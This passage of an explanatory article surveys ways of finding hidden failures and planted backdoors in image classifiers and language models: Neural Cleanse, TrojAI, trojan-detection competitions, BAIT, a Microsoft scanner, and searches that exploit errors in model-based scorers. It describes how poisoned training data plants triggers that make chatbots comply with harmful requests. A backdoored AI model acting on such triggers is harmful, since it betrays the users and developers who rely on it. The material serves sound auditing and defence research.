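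Deliberate searching revealed a difference that random sampling did not detect. After the researchers trained the classifier on the contractors' examples, finding a new failure took 26 minutes with the tool, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20. On about 100,000 randomly sampled sentences, the best classifier missed two injuries and the worst missed three, too small a difference to separate them. The doubling in search time may overstate the improvement. dmz suspects that the classifier partly learned to recognise the style of the contractors' examples, which would make those particular attacks harder without making the filter safer against others.

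## Can gradient search find failures that nobody has described?

Gradient search can find an input that nobody has thought of, but only for a kind of failure that somebody has described well enough to score. If the score is the loss on the correct label, the search finds pictures that the model mislabels. If the score is the probability of a certain sentence, the search finds texts that lead the model to produce it. A failure that doesn't affect the score doesn't affect the gradient, so the search can find it only by accident.

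Researchers can test how well gradient search finds undescribed failures by planting a backdoor, also called a trojan, in a model and checking whether the search recovers it. Someone who controls part of a model's training data can plant one. The model then behaves normally until its input contains a certain patch or phrase, the trigger, which sets off behaviour that the attacker chose. Ordinary test data won't reveal the backdoor because they don't contain the trigger, but the researcher who planted it knows what the search should find. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, which introduced a contest for tools that explain image classifiers, argues for this kind of test but concedes that it is only a basic sanity check, because many real bugs may not resemble trojans.

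### Looking for a patch that is too small

Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, looks for backdoors in image classifiers. The auditor needs the weights and some clean pictures, but doesn't have to know the trigger or the label it produces. Making a classifier call every picture an airplane normally takes a large change to the pictures, but a small patch is enough if someone has planted a backdoor for "airplane".

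For each label t, the search looks for a pattern p and a mask m, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, from 0 to 1:

$$\min_{m,\,p}\ \sum_{x} L\big(f((1-m)\,x + m\,p),\, t\big) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

The first term rewards a patch that sends every picture x to label t. The second penalises large patches, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Unlike an ordinary adversarial example, which only has to work on one picture, this patch has to work on all of them.

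The auditor then checks whether one label's patch is unusually small. As *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) explains, the anomaly index is the smallest patch's distance from the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation (the typical distance from the median). Suppose the median patch covers 60 pixels, the median absolute deviation is 4, and the "airplane" patch covers 15. The index is then 45/5.93, or 7.6, and anything above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor.

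The same paper takes an index above 2 to mean that the model is more than 95% likely to have a backdoor, which the threshold does not justify. If the patch sizes of a clean model followed a normal distribution, each label would have a 2.3% chance of falling that far below the median. The chance that at least one label does is about 21% with ten labels, and about 63% with the 43 labels of a common traffic-sign dataset.

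Once the search has reconstructed a trigger, the developer can retrain the network to ignore it. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that retraining cut the trigger's success rate to between 0.57% and 5.7% on digits, traffic signs and faces, with accuracy on ordinary inputs between 92% and 97%.

### Patches that nobody planted

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, sits in one place and works on pictures of every class. An attacker can break any of these assumptions, for instance by spreading a faint pattern over the whole picture. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that the search can also get stuck in a local minimum and miss even the patches it was designed to find. The paper also describes the opposite error, in which Neural Cleanse found nearly perfect triggers for labels that nobody had poisoned. One reconstructed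 trigger for a CIFAR-10 network looked like an actual airplane, and it met the search objective without being evidence of tampering.

TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence community, had the same difficulty on a larger scale. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes reconstructing triggers as "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme's competitive rounds. But models also developed "natural trojans" by learning shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker may be able to exploit these just as well.

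Natural trojans were a particular problem for object detectors, which locate and label several things in one picture. Clean detectors often had patches that worked more than 50% of the time, while the search's reconstructions of planted triggers often worked only 50% to 70% of the time. Success rate alone therefore couldn't distinguish natural trojans from planted ones, so the scanner ODSCAN also used the detector's confidence in each object.

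Existing scanners were also too slow for object detectors, which require many searches because a trigger may turn any one kind of object into any other. These scanners, including Neural Cleanse, took an average of 50 hours per model, while the competition allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising searches early. It classified 94% of models correctly, compared with 61% for scanners adapted from image classification.

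### The right behaviour from the wrong strings

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge tested whether searches could recover triggers from language models. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in each model, ten for each of 100 target strings. Each trigger was a text that made the model output its target. Contestants received all the targets, the triggers for 20 of them, and the model's weights from before and after the planting. They had to find the other 800 triggers.

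Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe the two scores. The reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR) measures how closely the model's output matches the target when the model receives a submitted string. Recall takes each planted trigger, finds the most similar submitted string, and averages the similarities, which depend on shared runs of words. The results for the smaller of the two models were:

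| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| Random text resembling the known triggers | about 0.14 | not measured |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, published code | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The winning team's strings produced nearly every target but were hardly closer to the planted triggers than random text was. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, written by that team (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024), reports that no contestant identified the planted triggers, so a recall of 0.167 doesn't mean that the team recovered a sixth of them.

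They also found that the search failed because the planted triggers didn't have the best score, so a better optimiser would not have helped. When they started the search from a planted trigger, it usually moved to a string that made the target more likely. Only about 33% of the planted triggers were local optima, where the search stayed put, and in the models from the practice phase the share was 5.5%. Fifty search steps from the planted triggers lowered the loss by about 30%, or 70% in the practice models. The team tried changing the score to favour planted triggers, but this didn't work.

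Results also depend heavily on settings. The winning team scored 0.068 on REASR with GCG as published and 0.987 with a tuned version. An auditor who ran only the published code would have concluded that most of the targets were unreachable.

### What an auditor can conclude from a found string

A string that produces the target proves that the model can fail in this way, but not that anybody planted the failure, because the search may find such strings in clean models too. To tell the difference, the auditor has to run the same search on comparable clean models and see whether it succeeds as easily.

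Ordinary associations also cause false alarms. In a model that judges film reviews, "magnificent" rightly pushes the answer towards "positive". Before the search begins, *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) therefore excludes words that naturally go with the suspected target. To do this, the auditor needs clean example prompts for every possible target.

An approximate trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, planted a five-token trigger in several models and then tried random parts of it. In the smallest model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, though other models needed more tokens. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that entirely different words could also work. An approximate trigger is therefore enough for an auditor who only wants to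 know whether to reject a model, but identifying the attacker or searching server logs for earlier uses of the trigger requires the original.

Real auditors would also know less than the contestants did. Straznickas and colleagues point out that a competent attacker wouldn't supply the list of bad outputs, a sample of triggers or the original model. In a 2026 look back at the competition, Maloyan questions whether existing methods for reconstructing triggers are suitable for reliable auditing, and suspects that the gap between the two scores grows with model size.

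### A trigger that has to work on every question

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 competition that did not specify which harmful output contestants had to produce. The organisers planted a different phrase in each of five chatbots built from the same seven-billion-parameter model. The phrase made the chatbot comply with any harmful request. Contestants had to find a phrase of 5 to 15 tokens that made the answers to a set of questions as harmful as possible. A separate reward model, trained on human preferences, scored the answers and gave lower scores to more harmful ones.

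One of the 12 entries contained one planted phrase exactly and another without its final exclamation mark. Summed over the five chatbots, the score (lower is better) was 12.0 without any phrase, −37.7 with the planted phrases and −33.4 for the best entry. Only one submitted phrase beat the planted one, scoring −7.1 against −5.2, and the two shared no tokens. The planted phrases were much closer to the best available answer than in 2023, probably because fewer other phrases happen to work when a phrase must work on every question. The organisers had also poisoned a quarter of the training data to make the backdoors strong.

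The two leading entries owed much of their success to comparing token embeddings across the five sibling chatbots, which an auditor could rarely do. Training on a trigger changes the embeddings of its tokens, so the contestants looked for the tokens whose embeddings differed most between the chatbots. For four of the chatbots, this cut the vocabulary from 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62. With 50 candidates, there are about 300 million possible five-token phrases, compared with more than 10²² for the full vocabulary. The phrase that beat the planted one came from a gradient-guided search instead.

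Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, have since released about 800 models with backdoors to test auditors under more realistic conditions. The auditor has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no sibling model or training data and doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor.

### When the auditor doesn't know the behaviour

Gradient search does worst when both the trigger and the behaviour are unknown. One TrojAI team adapted GCG and four similar methods to search for both at once, and ran them on language models, about half of which had backdoors. The methods' average ROC-AUC was 0.61, where guessing would give 0.5. ROC-AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one.

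The team's own method, BAIT, reached 0.98 without using gradients. It adds each token in the vocabulary, one at a time, to many ordinary prompts and lets the model continue. For most tokens, the continuation depends on the prompt, but after the first token of a planted target, a poisoned model tends to write out the rest of the target whatever the prompt was. BAIT therefore finds a sentence that nobody has described, but it relies on the backdoor producing a fixed sentence, as the backdoors in this test did. BAIT also came first, with a perfect 1.00, in the programme's round 19, which tested language models. Reese and colleagues still call the security of large language models an unsolved problem, because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.

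Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft also avoid searching the vocabulary. Language models memorise some of their training data, and poisoned models tend to reproduce the poisoned examples. Their scanner collects 510 such outputs from a model, picks out recurring strings, and ranks them by three signs of a trigger: the model gives the trigger little attention when processing the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its output differs from usual.

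*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed output and raised no alarm on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% (the 95% upper confidence bound). The scanner may also miss triggers that vary or depend on context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another method, which can provide clues about a trigger without activating the backdoor. On a model whose trigger was a tag announcing deployment, the method's top-ranked phrases were about being deployed, although none of them produced the planted output.

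BAIT and Microsoft's scanner both rely on a guess about what the hidden failure looks like. Such a guess can mislead, as it did in a puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street. Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, reports finding the backdoors in all three of the puzzle's main models, but only after putting considerable effort into looking for a secret token or passphrase that didn't exist. A gradient search that scored outputs by their resemblance to passwords would have been misdirected in the same way.

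### Letting another model score the failure

An evaluator who can't name the failure might describe it in general terms and leave the details to other models. One model could rate how plausible a request x is, and another how dangerous the tested model's response f(x) is. The search would then maximise

$$S(x) = P(x) + D\big(f(x)\big)$$

A high total may mean that a plausible request leads to a dangerous response. It may also mean that P rated gibberish as plausible, or that D rated a harmless response as dangerous. The search makes whichever changes raise the total fastest. P and D are neural networks with adversarial examples of their own, so the search can exploit their errors as easily as faults in the tested model.

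Straznickas and colleagues saw this happen with a score for fluency. They penalised texts with high perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model. The search found texts with lower perplexity, but to a human reader these were less fluent than ordinary texts with the same score. To prevent similar loopholes, the organisers of the 2024 competition banned phrases that contained instructions of their own or made the chatbot give the same harmful answer every time.

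A simple model shows how much of a high score may be error. Suppose the score is the true danger T plus an independent error E, and both follow bell curves centred on zero, with variances σ_T² and σ_E². Among inputs with score s, the average true danger is

$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid S = s] = s\,\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

If the variances are equal, half of any high score is error. Averaging ten scorers with independent errors would raise the true share from 1/2 to 10/11. If the scorers share half of their error variance, the true share reaches only 65% with ten scorers and can't exceed 67% with any number. Shared errors are likely, since adversarial examples for one network often work on another. A gradient search would probably do worse than this formula suggests, because it can reach inputs outside the range where anyone has measured the errors.

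Straznickas and colleagues suggest measuring fluency with larger models or with several at once. They also note that different models may assign different perplexities to an optimised text, which might help to detect it. An evaluator can therefore leave one scoring model out of the search and use it to check the results afterwards.

People can also check the results. Suppose a search tries 256,000 texts, of which 25 cause real failures, and the scorer flags 80% of those but also 0.1% of the rest. It then flags 20 real failures and 256 false ones. A reviewer can read those 276 responses in a day or two and discard the 93% that are wrong. But the reviewer never sees the five failures that the scorer missed, or any that the search didn't reach because the texts around them scored low. Review also catches only failures that a person can recognise, and a person may miss a subtle flaw in a long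 program.

If a person approves every change during the search, as Redwood Research's contractors did, errors in the score have less chance to build up. But that person still has to know what kind of failure to look for.
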